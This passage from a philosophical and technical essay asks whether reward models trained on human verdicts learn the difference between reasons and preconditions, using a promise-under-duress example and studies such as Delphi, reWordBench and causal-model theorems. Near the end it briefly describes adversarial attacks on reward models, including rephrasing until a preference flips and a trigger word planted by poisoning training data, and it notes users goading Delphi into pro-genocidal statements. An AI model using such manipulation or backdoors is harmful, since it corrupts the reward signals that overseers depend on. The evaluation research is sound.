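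We could also combine the two properties into one, "keeps a free promise", which resembles Raz's complete reason. Dietrich and List show that, by combining properties this way, we can represent any theory in their framework with one relevant property for each option. At the extreme, the property might be "being this option in this context", which would fit any set of verdicts without explaining them. They conclude that we have to decide which properties are admissible before asking what we can learn about reasons from a set of verdicts, so we can't base that decision on the verdicts themselves.

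Verdicts do settle some questions once we fix the list of admissible properties. Dietrich and List call a theory atomistic if adding the same properties to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. The second description of the promise is not atomistic. An option whose only property is doing what he said ties with an option that has neither property, but it wins once we add freedom from duress to both. No fixed weights for the two properties can produce that pattern.

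The additive model in the first section can match verdicts about ordinary promises made under duress, but it fails on solemn and trivial ones. Enough verdicts can therefore show that duress cancels a promise instead of outweighing it, but not whether freedom from duress is a precondition, a second reason or part of the same reason.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a problem with the list itself in his blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, though the post is mainly about a version of the framework that explains people's preferences. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because you prefer the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model on which only the cup's colour matters would correctly predict your choice. Schwarz thinks Dietrich and List don't say what makes taste, and not colour, the property that matters. They could say that taste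 is your reason for choosing, but then they would be using reasons to define what matters and couldn't use what matters to explain reasons.

The cups are an easier example than the promise because their record was only missing a case, whereas the table of promises and duress was complete. Serving the coffee in a blue cup would supply the missing case and show whether you care about colour.

Schwarz's other example shows why a list of what matters may leave out reasons altogether. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. But it rains whether or not you carry one, so the outcome with the umbrella is better because you stay dry, not because it rains. Schwarz therefore separates two roles for reasons. Some are things a person ultimately cares about, such as being dry, and others are facts, such as rain, that suggest an option will bring those things about.

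The man's promise is more like the rain, since he has promised whether he rakes or not. He is also free from duress whether he rakes or not, yet Dancy calls only the promise a reason. Schwarz suggests that a reason of either kind might be whatever makes an otherwise similar option better or worse. That doesn't separate the two facts either, because in the gated model removing the duress makes raking better, just as adding the promise does.

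### Judgements that break the tie

People can make judgements that separate models 1 and 2. The most direct kind compares outcomes across contexts, such as keeping a promise with never having made one. This table gives each model's predictions, along with those of the zero-average convention when the data contain equal numbers of kept and broken promises:

| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 | Zero average |
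|---|---|---|---|
| K preferred to B | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| K preferred to N | 50% | 73% | 62% |
| N preferred to B | 73% | 50% | 62% |

If a hundred people compared K with N, model 1 predicts that about 50 would choose K, and model 2 predicts about 73. Chance would rarely move the first number by more than ten, so a small survey could tell the models apart if the formula holds across contexts as well as within them. In principle, one reliable comparison between two prompts fixes the difference between their added numbers, so a thousand prompts would need 999 such comparisons that link them all together.

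If people compare a story in which a man promises to rake his neighbour's leaves and does so with one in which he does neither, they may prefer the first because the leaves got raked. It would be better to have him rake in both stories and promise in only one. Model 1 then predicts that people will be indifferent between the two, and model 2 predicts that they will prefer the story with the promise.

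Comparing values across contexts also reveals differences that don't show up in advice about what to do next. In *Promising to Do Wrong*, an agent called Baker can give funds to Classics, which is worth 8, or to History, which is worth 10. If keeping a promise adds 0.5 and breaking one subtracts 0.5, then promising the funds to Classics changes the values to 8.5 and 9.5. She should still give them to History. Model 1 would make the values 8 and 9, and model 2 would make them 9 and 10, so all three scorings favour History by one point. But they differ on whether she should have made the promise. It lowers the value of her best option by one point in model 1, by half a point in the article's scoring, and not at all in model 2.

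Judgements of how strong a reason is are a second source of evidence, and they can separate some facts that yes-or-no verdicts can't. People may think that a man has a stronger reason to keep a solemn promise than a trivial one. But if duress only determines whether he has a reason at all, then when there is no duress, a friendlier request from the neighbour won't make his reason stronger. The promise and the freedom from duress would then affect the score differently, even though they were interchangeable in the table of four cases.

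This works less well if preconditions also come in degrees. Suppose mild pressure weakens a promise without cancelling it, so that the score is the seriousness of the promise multiplied by how freely the man made it. Both factors then change the score gradually, and we can't tell from the multiplication which one is the reason. Dancy's intensifiers cause the same difficulty, since they also change the score without being reasons.

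The remaining kind of judgement is about whether to bring about a precondition. We can ask people whether the man has any reason to promise just because he would keep the promise. If they say no, they reject model 2. To learn this from ordinary comparisons, developers would have to move the promise out of the prompt and into the responses, with one advising him to promise and the other advising him not to. The added number would then be the same for both responses, so it would cancel out and the comparison could show the difference between the models.

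This test shows whether people treat a fact as a goal, which is not quite the same as whether it is a reason. The neighbour's illness is a reason to rake her leaves, but nobody should make her ill to create that reason. The test would stop a value model from rewarding an agent for creating illness or promises, but it wouldn't separate Dancy's reasons from his preconditions, since people may have no reason to create either kind of fact. It can also mislead when a reason already applies. Once the man has promised to rake, he may have a reason to make sure he can.

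People's answers about whether there is a reason to bring something about can be hard to interpret. Dean Spears (2020) reported that nearly three-quarters of survey participants saw a reason to create a person just because that person's life would be happy. Frick takes the opposite view to be the common one. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, objects that several confounding factors make the study invalid. A survey about promises would risk similar confounding, because people might approve of making a promise on the grounds that keeping it would show that the person who made it is trustworthy. Frick accepts that this can be a reason to make a promise.

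## Why might matching human verdicts be enough?

Separating a reason from its precondition takes carefully designed questions, so a developer might wonder whether a value model needs to separate them at all. The best argument that it doesn't is a dilemma. If the distinction changes a verdict, developers can collect that verdict and train the model on it. If it changes no verdicts, a model that ignores the distinction gives the same advice as one that respects it, so nothing practical is lost.

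This argument is a reconstruction, and no author defends all of it. The philosopher James Dreier thinks the differences between views that give the same verdicts matter little, but he is writing about moral theories, not models. Researchers who train models on verdicts have shown that a model can learn a lot from them, but some of these researchers also think that verdicts alone are not enough.

### How much data would it take?

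When a solemn promise was extorted, the additive model gives a 95% probability that a person would prefer the man to rake, but the right figure is 50%. Once someone has noticed the mistake, they can confirm it with a few human judgements. If ten people judge the case, the chance that eight or more favour raking is about 5% if the true figure is 50%, and about 99% if it is 95%.

Finding comparisons that turn on a solemn but extorted promise takes more work. Suppose that one comparison in 500 depends on a promise having been extorted, and that one in 20 of those promises is solemn. Developers who collect comparisons at random would then need about 100,000 to get ten that involve a solemn, extorted promise. Promises have other preconditions too. The man's promise might give him no reason to rake if the neighbour lied about what it involved, or if she has since released him from it.

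Preconditions can also fail together. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰ possible cases, or just over a million. People don't have to label them all, because a model can extrapolate, perhaps from one standard case and 20 others that each change a single fact. Its predictions for the remaining cases then depend on how it combines facts. Suppose the neighbour both threatened the man and lied to him, and no training case includes both. Two models could fit all 21 training cases and still disagree about this one. A model in which either fact cancels an ordinary promise gives a 50% probability that people would prefer raking, while a model that subtracts 2 points for each fact gives 12%.

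Labelling every pair of changes would settle this and bring the total to 211 cases. Adding every set of three would bring it to 1,351. These numbers are manageable for one kind of promise, but stopping there assumes that verdicts on larger combinations can be predicted from smaller ones. A model will therefore learn the distinction from a manageable amount of extra data only if it already tends to combine facts roughly as people do.

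Results from Delphi, an experimental system, give some idea of how much data a model needs to match human judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training data, fewer than 2,000 judgements. Training on all of it raised accuracy to 93.2%, roughly halving the error rate. Some of the remaining errors may come from disagreement among the crowdworkers, which more data would not remove.

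The choice of cases seems to have mattered more than their number. A training set that included fuller descriptions, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7% accuracy, while a set seven times larger of only simple actions, such as "speaking", gave 87.1%. This is encouraging for the deflationary view, because it suggests developers can teach a model about context without labelling an enormous number of cases.

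Someone still has to think of the right cases, though. To train an improved version, Delphi+, the researchers chose 78,131 queries that members of the public had typed into an online demo. They showed each query and Delphi's answer to at least three annotators, who corrected the answers they thought were wrong. The public had done much of the searching for free. That worked for a website whose mistakes were mostly embarrassing, but it would be a bad way to find mistakes in a system that acts on its verdicts. Crowdworkers may also be the wrong people to label some cases. Most adults can judge an extorted promise, but fewer could say whether a patient understood enough about a drug trial for her consent to count.

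### If the verdicts are the same, is anything lost?

Philosophers have debated this in connection with *consequentializing*, which means rewriting a moral theory so that it judges acts by ranking their outcomes but still gives the same verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think it would be wrong for him to do so. Two broken promises seem worse than one, so a theory that ranks outcomes appears to give the wrong verdict. But the theory can agree with most people if it gives Abe his own ranking, in which breaking his promise is worse than two other people breaking theirs.

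In his 2011 article, *In Defense of Consequentializing*, Dreier argues that we can rewrite every plausible moral theory this way. He also thinks the rewritten theory is the same view in a different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. On his account, what matters are the "active ingredients", the features of an act and its outcome that affect whether we ought to do it.

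Dietrich and List compare this position to instrumentalism about science, the view that a scientific theory's main purpose is to fit the observations. For an instrumentalist, it matters little which of two theories we accept if both predict the same observations. A scientific realist thinks at most one of them can be true, because they make conflicting claims about things nobody can observe. Douglas Portmore takes the realist side about morality. He accepts that we can consequentialize any remotely plausible moral theory, a thesis that *Going Algorithmic* presents alongside Dreier's. But he thinks a moral theory should say what makes acts right, and two theories can disagree about that while agreeing on which acts are right.

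Portmore's reply is a good one for moral theories, but it less clearly applies to value models. A developer who wants a model to score a chatbot's answers isn't looking for an explanation of what makes acts right. According to the encyclopedia, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) similarly accept that consequentializing a theory may misrepresent its explanation, but value the result because it represents the verdicts faithfully. Their view seems a better basis for the deflationary view than Dreier's, because it allows that theories with the same verdicts can differ in substance.

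It requires the verdicts to match, which may not always be possible. Campbell Brown denies that every theory can be consequentialized, as Schroeder (2017) notes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. One of Brown's examples is a theory that says every available act is wrong in some situations. A ranking of outcomes normally puts at least one outcome at the top, and so permits the act that leads to it. Similarly, a reward model whose scores have no natural zero can't express the verdict that both responses are wrong.

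There is also a question about which verdicts have to match. Seth Lazar (2017) consequentializes his own moral theory so that he can apply it when people lack information. Verdicts about cases in which all the facts are known don't always determine what to do in those situations. Suppose that a solemn promise is worth 5 points, and that the man has a reason worth 4 points not to rake, because he would miss his daughter's concert. The table shows how far the gated and additive models favour raking:

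| What the man knows | Gated model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| The promise was free | +1 | +1 |
| The promise was extorted | −4 | −1 |
| There is a 30% chance that it was extorted | −0.5 | +0.4 |

(The last row is an average weighted by probability, which for the gated model is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4.) Under both models, he should rake if the promise was free and go to the concert if it was extorted. When he isn't sure, perhaps because he can't tell whether a remark of the neighbour's was a threat, the models' outputs are opposite. Someone who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that the distinction changed no verdict. Defenders of the deflationary view can reply that developers should collect verdicts about uncertain cases too, but developers would then need more cases.

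Models that agree now may also respond differently to correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which an act is right if God wills it, and God, being perfectly good, wills whatever produces the most pleasure. This theory gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism. But if its supporters became convinced that God willed torture, they would have to conclude that torture was right, while utilitarians would not.

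Something similar could happen with value models. Suppose people come to believe that a threat to someone's job counts as duress. A few new examples might be enough to correct a model with a single gate for duress on every kind of promise, while a model that had memorised its verdicts case by case might need new labels for each kind. The wrong structure would then be a practical disadvantage, even if the two models agreed on everything before the change. But the disadvantage might be small if labels are easy to collect.

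### How well do models predict verdicts?

Delphi's record is good on ordinary cases. Jiang and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether its answers to 1,000 held-out examples were plausible, and reported 92.8% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4, without any examples to follow, scored 79.5%. This measure is fairly generous, because people may accept an answer as plausible even if they would have given a slightly different one.

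Delphi's verdicts also changed with the context. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), Delphi's answer to "speaking loudly in a library" is that it's rude. The answer changes to "okay" if the library is no longer in use or is on fire, and back to rude if the speaker has lied about there being a fire.

To test this more systematically, the researchers wrote 259 situations with contexts of varying complexity. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's verdicts. When they also counted the size of the change, agreement fell to 74.5%. The lower figure is more relevant here because duress lowers the score for raking in both the gated and the additive model, so only the size of the change might tell the two models apart.

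Delphi's failures were often strange. The public sent it more than four million queries, and Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how quickly visitors got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. It also rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. The researchers' own examples of difficult queries include "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Another, reported in Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, is running a red light because you are in a hurry.

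The examples about jobs and hurrying resemble the additive model's mistakes. Creating jobs is usually a reason to do something, and a model that adds a fixed bonus for it might apply that bonus to genocide too. But a simpler explanation is that the Norm Bank contains few sentences like these, in which case more data might be enough. The Delphi+ results give this some support. On 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has a certain human right, Delphi disagreed with 1.3% and Delphi+ with 0.7%.

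Jiang and colleagues think a system that learns from people's verdicts also needs principles to correct the prejudices it picks up, so they don't hold the deflationary view themselves. As a demonstration, they built a version that breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Its accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on morally charged queries that had been difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank. This suggests that explicit rules can help with unusual cases while making ordinary verdicts slightly worse, but it is only indirect evidence about structure because the rules don't mark any fact as a precondition.

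General-purpose language models have since become good at predicting social judgements without special training. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing in a job interview. They had ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate each behaviour was, from 0 to 9, and asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

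| Model | Average error, in points | Participants further from the average than the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them to guess the average but asked participants only for their own opinions. The models could also use decimals, though they still beat at least 96% of participants with their estimates rounded to whole numbers. The scenarios concern manners more than morals, although Jiang and colleagues cite work in moral psychology that finds no clear boundary between the two.

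The models' largest errors often involved a setting that changes how people judge a behaviour. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.0 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 1.27, and the other three models also predicted too low a rating. Strimling and colleagues suggest that mumbling usually sounds bad but is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. They also found that the models tended to make errors in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. A developer who used one model to check another would therefore miss some of these errors.

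It is hard to tell from the models' overall accuracy how well they handle context. Adding a fixed score for each behaviour to a fixed score for each setting might predict many of the ratings. The results would be better evidence of functional structure if the models were much more accurate than that sum.

### Can a network learn the roles by itself?

A network might acquire functional structure from verdicts without having any explicit structure. Jiang and colleagues make a related point when they contrast modern machine learning, which picks up implicit patterns from examples, with older systems of logical rules that broke down on varied real-world inputs. It doesn't take much machinery to get the right behaviour for promises. Many neural networks contain units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Let *s* be the seriousness of a promise,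 and let *d* be 1 if there was duress and 0 if there wasn't. Such a unit could compute

max(0, s − w·d)

where *w* is a weight that the network learns. If the promise was free, the unit outputs *s*. If *w* is at least 5, it outputs zero for any extorted promise, even a solemn one. This is exactly how the gated model behaves.

Whether training produces this behaviour depends on the examples. If the training data contain only ordinary promises, for which *s* is 2, any value of *w* from 2 upwards fits them perfectly. If *w* starts near zero and training raises it until the errors disappear at 2, the unit will handle trivial extorted promises correctly, but it will give a solemn one a score of 3, which means a 95% probability that people prefer raking. Training will not raise *w* further until the data include a solemn promise made under duress.

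A network can learn a gate, which removes one argument for building explicit components, but a network trained on a particular set of verdicts may not have learned one. Delphi's answers about the library suggest that it learned something like a gate. But Strimling and colleagues suspect that statistical patterns in text may not be enough to learn when a setting overrides the usual associations of a behaviour, though they call this speculative because they didn't look inside the models.

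### Three grades of fidelity

How plausible the deflationary view is depends on what a model has to match. The library cases illustrate three possibilities:

| What the model matches | Example | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on familiar cases | Speaking loudly in a library is rude | Whether the model can handle unfamiliar cases |
| Verdicts across contexts and interventions | It is okay if the library has closed down, or is on fire | Whether the tests covered enough changes |
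| Role judgements | In the closed library, there is no reason to be quiet; in the fire, there is a stronger reason to shout | Whether the model uses these roles when it scores acts |

The deflationary view is distinctive but hard to believe if it means that matching familiar verdicts is enough. Delphi's 92.8% score is mostly evidence about familiar verdicts, as are many of the ratings that Strimling and colleagues collected. A developer can't tell from such high scores whether they have built the gated model or the additive one.

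The view is more plausible if the model must also match people's verdicts when only one fact about a situation changes. For example, someone might change a free promise into an extorted one that is just as solemn. But a model that matched people across all such changes would already have the functional structure that the structural view requires. Delphi's 74.5% on the 259 situations is much less impressive than its headline accuracy, but it is closer to a test of this kind of matching.

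Matching people's role judgements takes more than matching their verdicts. Delphi outputs "okay" for speaking loudly in both the closed library and the burning one, and both verdicts are right. To match the role judgements too, a model would have to indicate that the noise disturbs nobody in the closed library, whereas in the fire the need to warn people outweighs the disturbance. The evaluations of Delphi didn't test this, and Strimling and colleagues told their models not to justify their estimates. A model that passed such a test would make the distinction at least in its outputs, so anyone who thinks this level of matching is enough is no longer claiming that a value model can do without the distinction.

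Even then, the model's answers about roles might have little to do with its scores, so a test of role judgements is useful only alongside a test of how verdicts change with the facts. Since people may disagree about roles, a defender of the deflationary view might prefer to drop role judgements and require only that verdicts match across contexts and interventions. Supporters of the structural view could accept that standard but would still want to know how a test on a few hundred cases could show that a model meets it.

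## Does judging new situations well require the right structure?

Consider two models of the rule that the man ought to rake only if he promised (F) and nobody put him under duress (E). Each fact counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. One model adds the two numbers and approves of raking if the sum is above 1.5. The other multiplies them and approves if the product is above 0.5. They agree on all four yes-or-no cases, but not when the neighbour extorts a promise that is twice as strong:

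| Case | F | E | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary promise, free | 1 | 1 | 2: rake | 1: rake |
| Ordinary promise, extorted | 1 | 0 | 1: no | 0: no |
| No promise, no duress | 0 | 1 | 1: no | 0: no |
| No promise, duress | 0 | 0 | 0: no | 0: no |
| Very solemn promise, extorted | 2 | 0 | 2: rake | 0: no |

These simplified versions of the additive and gated models show how little ordinary testing can do to distinguish the two. When E is 1, both models approve exactly when F is above 0.5, so they agree about every freely made promise, however trivial or solemn. They also agree when the neighbour applied moderate pressure and E is 0.5, because both then require F to be above 1. Their thresholds differ widely only as E approaches zero. When E is 0.25, the additive model requires F to be above 1.25, while the gated model requires it to be above 2.

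The adding model can keep its structure when the solemn extorted promise is added to the training data. With a weight of 1.5 on E and the threshold raised to 2, it gets all five cases right and still matches the multiplying model on every free promise. But it now approves an extorted promise of strength 3. As long as a stronger promise adds more to the total, a strong enough promise will outweigh any duress.

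So a model with the wrong structure can pass a test and then fail on a slightly more extreme case. This doesn't prove the more general claim that every good judge of new situations must have the right structure. The closest thing to a proof of that claim comes from work on causal models.

### What a robust agent must have learned

A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

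The changes are "local interventions", in which something outside the environment alters one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. They also include mixtures, in which each intervention happens with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its *regret* is the expected utility of the best available policy minus that of its own policy. A regret bound is an amount δ that this difference never exceeds, whichever change occurs.

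An invented example shows why good decisions reveal causal knowledge. An adviser is helping the man decide whether to rake or go to his daughter's concert, and she can't see whether the neighbour threatened him. Suppose raking is worth 1 point more than the concert if he promised freely and 4 points less if he was threatened. If the probability of a threat is p, raking is better on average by (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p, points. The adviser should recommend raking if p is below 20%.

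We can learn how temper affects threats using only the adviser's advice about raking. Let q be the probability that a quick-tempered neighbour makes a threat. We tell the adviser that someone will force the neighbour to make a threat with probability m and will otherwise leave her alone, so the overall probability of a threat is m + (1 − m)q. We then ask for advice at many values of m. If the adviser always gives the best advice and switches to the concert when m is 10%, then 0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, and q is about 11%. If we repeat this after making the neighbour calm, and the adviser switches at 16%, then calm neighbours make threats about 5% of the time.

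Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same idea. They ask what the agent would do under many mixtures of interventions, find where its decision switches, and solve for the probabilities. In almost all decision problems of the kind they study, this recovers the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's utility, directly or through other variables. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on expected utility.

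Agents don't need to be perfect. If we allow the adviser a regret of 0.1 points, the switch could come anywhere between a threat probability of 18% and 22%. If we allow 0.2 points, the range is 16% to 24%. In this example, the error in what we recover is proportional to the regret, and Richens and Everitt prove that it grows in the same way in general when regret is small. Weak causal links may disappear from the recovered diagram. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out a policy with low regret.

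### Relevant facts and their roles

The theorem doesn't show that a robust agent needs explicit structure. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who can query the policy under every intervention can work out whatever they could learn from the causal model. The adviser might be a neural network with no component for tempers or threats. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes such results as ones where researchers recover the world model by querying the agent with different inputs.

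Another obstacle to using the theorem to support the structural view is that Richens and Everitt assume the utility function is known and exclude changes to it, whereas a value model is supposed to provide that function. To apply the theorem, we have to treat people's verdicts as part of the environment and the value model as an agent whose task is to predict them. We can do this because the theorem covers ordinary prediction tasks. The facts of the case then cause the verdict, and the value model must keep its errors small when someone intervenes on those facts.

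A model that manages this must reflect an arrow to the verdict from the promise and another from duress, but none from the colour of the rake. It has to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. But the diagram doesn't separate reasons from preconditions, because both affect the verdict and so both get an arrow. The adding and multiplying models have the same diagram.

The models differ in the verdict they attach to each combination of facts, and a full causal model includes those verdicts. If the interventions produce promises that are both solemn and extorted, an agent with low regret must handle them as the multiplying model does. The theorem therefore supports the claim that reliable models need functional structure, although that was already clear for any model that matches people on every case. The theorem doesn't help identify which fact is the reason, because F × E equals E × F, so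 the two facts could still swap roles.

The theorem is more informative about cases with missing information. Most descriptions of promises don't mention whether anyone made a threat, so a value model has to estimate this from other details, such as the neighbour's temper. Richens and Everitt's result implies that a model whose verdicts stay good when those details change must have learned how the details affect one another. This is a substantial requirement, but it mostly concerns learning how the world works. The gated and additive models could contain the same information about tempers and threats and still give different verdicts on a solemn extorted promise.

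The guarantee also depends on the demanding assumption that the agent copes with interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to have learned less. They don't cover the arrival of new variables, so the theorem doesn't apply to a precondition that no earlier case involved, such as whether the man had taken a new drug that makes people agree to anything. Their proof also applies only when the agent's decision doesn't change the environment that determines its utility, which rules out an adviser who can recommend making a promise in the first place.

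Later work relaxes this last restriction. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the result to sequences of decisions in which earlier choices affect later ones. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many different goals. It also distinguishes such theorems from older ones, like Leonard Savage's, that fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent's behaviour. We may be able to fit a world model even to an agent that acts at random and doesn't need one. The newer theorems show what an agent needs to succeed, but none of them shows that training on verdicts will provide it.

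### What the comparisons have to cover

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat each comparison as an experiment in which the prompt and the two responses are the treatment and the person's choice is the outcome. A reward model has to predict the outcomes of experiments that nobody ran, and they set out assumptions under which it can.

One assumption is that the recorded choice is the one that person would make when shown those texts. Another is that the texts people see are unrelated to what they would prefer. The second assumption fails when people write their own prompts. Doctors, for example, ask more technical questions than other people and may also prefer more technical answers, so a model could wrongly predict that everyone who asks a technical question wants jargon.

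The standard third assumption is that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing, which is unrealistic for ordinary language. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions, that a limited set of features determines the score and that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. A model can then judge a new text from the choices people made about other texts with the same features.

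Solemn extorted promises are a missing combination in this sense, and a flexible model could learn to judge them from data covering extorted promises of every strength. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. The multiplying model illustrates this, because it judges the solemn case correctly after training on only the four simple ones. Structure and coverage can therefore partly substitute for each other, and the dispute between the deflationary and structural views is largely about which is easier to supply.

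Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a feature of the prompt matters only if it changes the difference between the two responses' scores, because a number added to both cancels out. For example, whether the prompt asks for a summary or a short story matters because a summary should be more concise. Duress passes this test because it makes raking worse relative to not raking. But the neighbour's illness, which is a reason, passes it too, so the test again separates relevant facts from irrelevant ones rather than reasons from preconditions.

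Their first experiment shows how hard even that can be. They used UltraFeedback, a set of responses with scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They created artificial preferences by giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following a weight of three quarters, and then trained reward models on data in which the two features were correlated to different degrees. The models saw only the texts and the choices. The researchers tested them on new examples with the same correlation, and on others where the correlation was negative:

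| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would hardly notice the difference between these models. Guessing gives 50%, so at a correlation of 0.9 the models lost more than half their advantage over guessing when the correlation reversed. Correlated features are realistic, since these two have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole. But the true rule was a simple weighted sum with no preconditions. The models did badly because they couldn't learn how much each feature mattered, and a built-in distinction between reasons and preconditions wouldn't have helped.

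A second experiment comes closer to testing explicit structure. Some people rate chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so what counts in favour of an answer depends on the rater's aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three models. The first was a basic model that received the aim as an extra input. The second had a shared network for reading the text and a separate output for each aim. The third had the same design plus a component that predicted the aim from the shared network's internal representation of the text, and training discouraged representations that made the aim easy to predict.

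When helpfulness raters saw only ordinary requests in training and harmlessness raters saw only dangerous ones, all three models scored just under 55% on the opposite pairings. Every model improved as the researchers mixed the pairings. The model with separate outputs did better than the basic one, and the model with the extra component did best. Suitable structure therefore helped when training included some of the opposite pairings, but couldn't make up for having none. The researchers had to tell the models each rater's aim, which datasets rarely record. They suggest asking people to explain their choices, though whether training on stated reasons makes a model more reliable is a separate question.

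### Does the right structure adapt faster?

A model that misjudges a new situation at first can still be useful if a few corrections fix it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that a model whose causal arrows point the right way would adapt faster than any rival. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2021), Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues found that this isn't always true.

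Le Priol and colleagues studied one cause and one effect, each with K possible values. Suppose the cause is the kind of situation, the effect is the verdict, and K is 20. A causal model stores how common each situation is and how often each verdict follows it, while an anticausal model stores how common each verdict is and how often each situation led to it. Both can fit the original data perfectly. If the mix of situations changes but people judge each one as before, the causal model has to update 20 numbers and the anticausal model 420. They proved that the anticausal model starts at least K times as far from its new optimum as the causal model does, measured by squared distance, and that this distance largely determines how fast each model learns.

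The result can reverse when the intervention is on the effect. Suppose people start giving verdicts at fixed rates, whatever the situation. The causal model has to adjust its verdict rates separately for each of the 20 kinds of situation. The anticausal model has to adjust them only once, but it also has to unlearn the link between verdicts and situations. If the new rates are far enough from the old ones, the anticausal model learns faster. This happened in one set of simulations, although the causal model was still faster on average across both kinds of intervention. With data generated in another way, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect.

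This refutes the general claim that the right causal structure always adapts fastest. It is less damaging to the structural view, which is mainly about new situations, where the cause is what changes. People do revise their verdicts, for example by coming to regard a threat to someone's job as duress, but they don't usually stop taking account of the facts altogether.

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, tested larger systems of 10 and 20 variables. Every model used a small network to predict each variable, and the models differed only in which other variables each network could use. Networks that could use only a variable's causes generalised and adapted best when data were scarce, and their advantage was larger when each variable had few causes. However, the researchers gave the models a list of variables, whereas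 a value model has to extract them from text. Their causal structure also specifies only which inputs to use, not how to combine them. A model that adds F and E uses the right inputs, so it would count as causal in this sense, but it would still approve of the solemn extorted promise.

### When the wording changes and the meaning doesn't

Existing models often fail to ignore irrelevant details, which is more basic than combining facts correctly. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the examples in a standard test for reward models in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. For example, they paraphrased texts, added typing errors and put spaces around punctuation marks. Some leading models that scored above 95% on the original test did much worse on the altered versions, occasionally worse than chance.

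The mathematics questions show how a model can get a high score for the wrong reason. In the original test, every correct solution gave its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one gave it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The original test had no boxed wrong answers, so it couldn't distinguish a model that checked the mathematics from one that partly relied on the box.

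Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. Across all the alterations, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points on chat examples and 20.7 on reasoning. The new model's fell by 7.9 and 15.8, though it was about three points less accurate on the unaltered chat examples. The training also helped with alterations other than paraphrases.

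*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) formally defines the problem. A reward model is unstable on a pair of responses if some change reverses the model's preference but not people's. The study uses three methods to find such changes. One finds the words that most affect the model's scores and has GPT-4o rephrase them until the preference flips. Another adds a sentence to the better response warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. The last uses a trigger word that someone has planted by tampering with the training data.

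These tests are demanding, and they are poor evidence of how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because a method that keeps rephrasing until it succeeds is searching for the worst case. The warnings are also somewhat relevant, since a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it comes with a statement that it is misleading.

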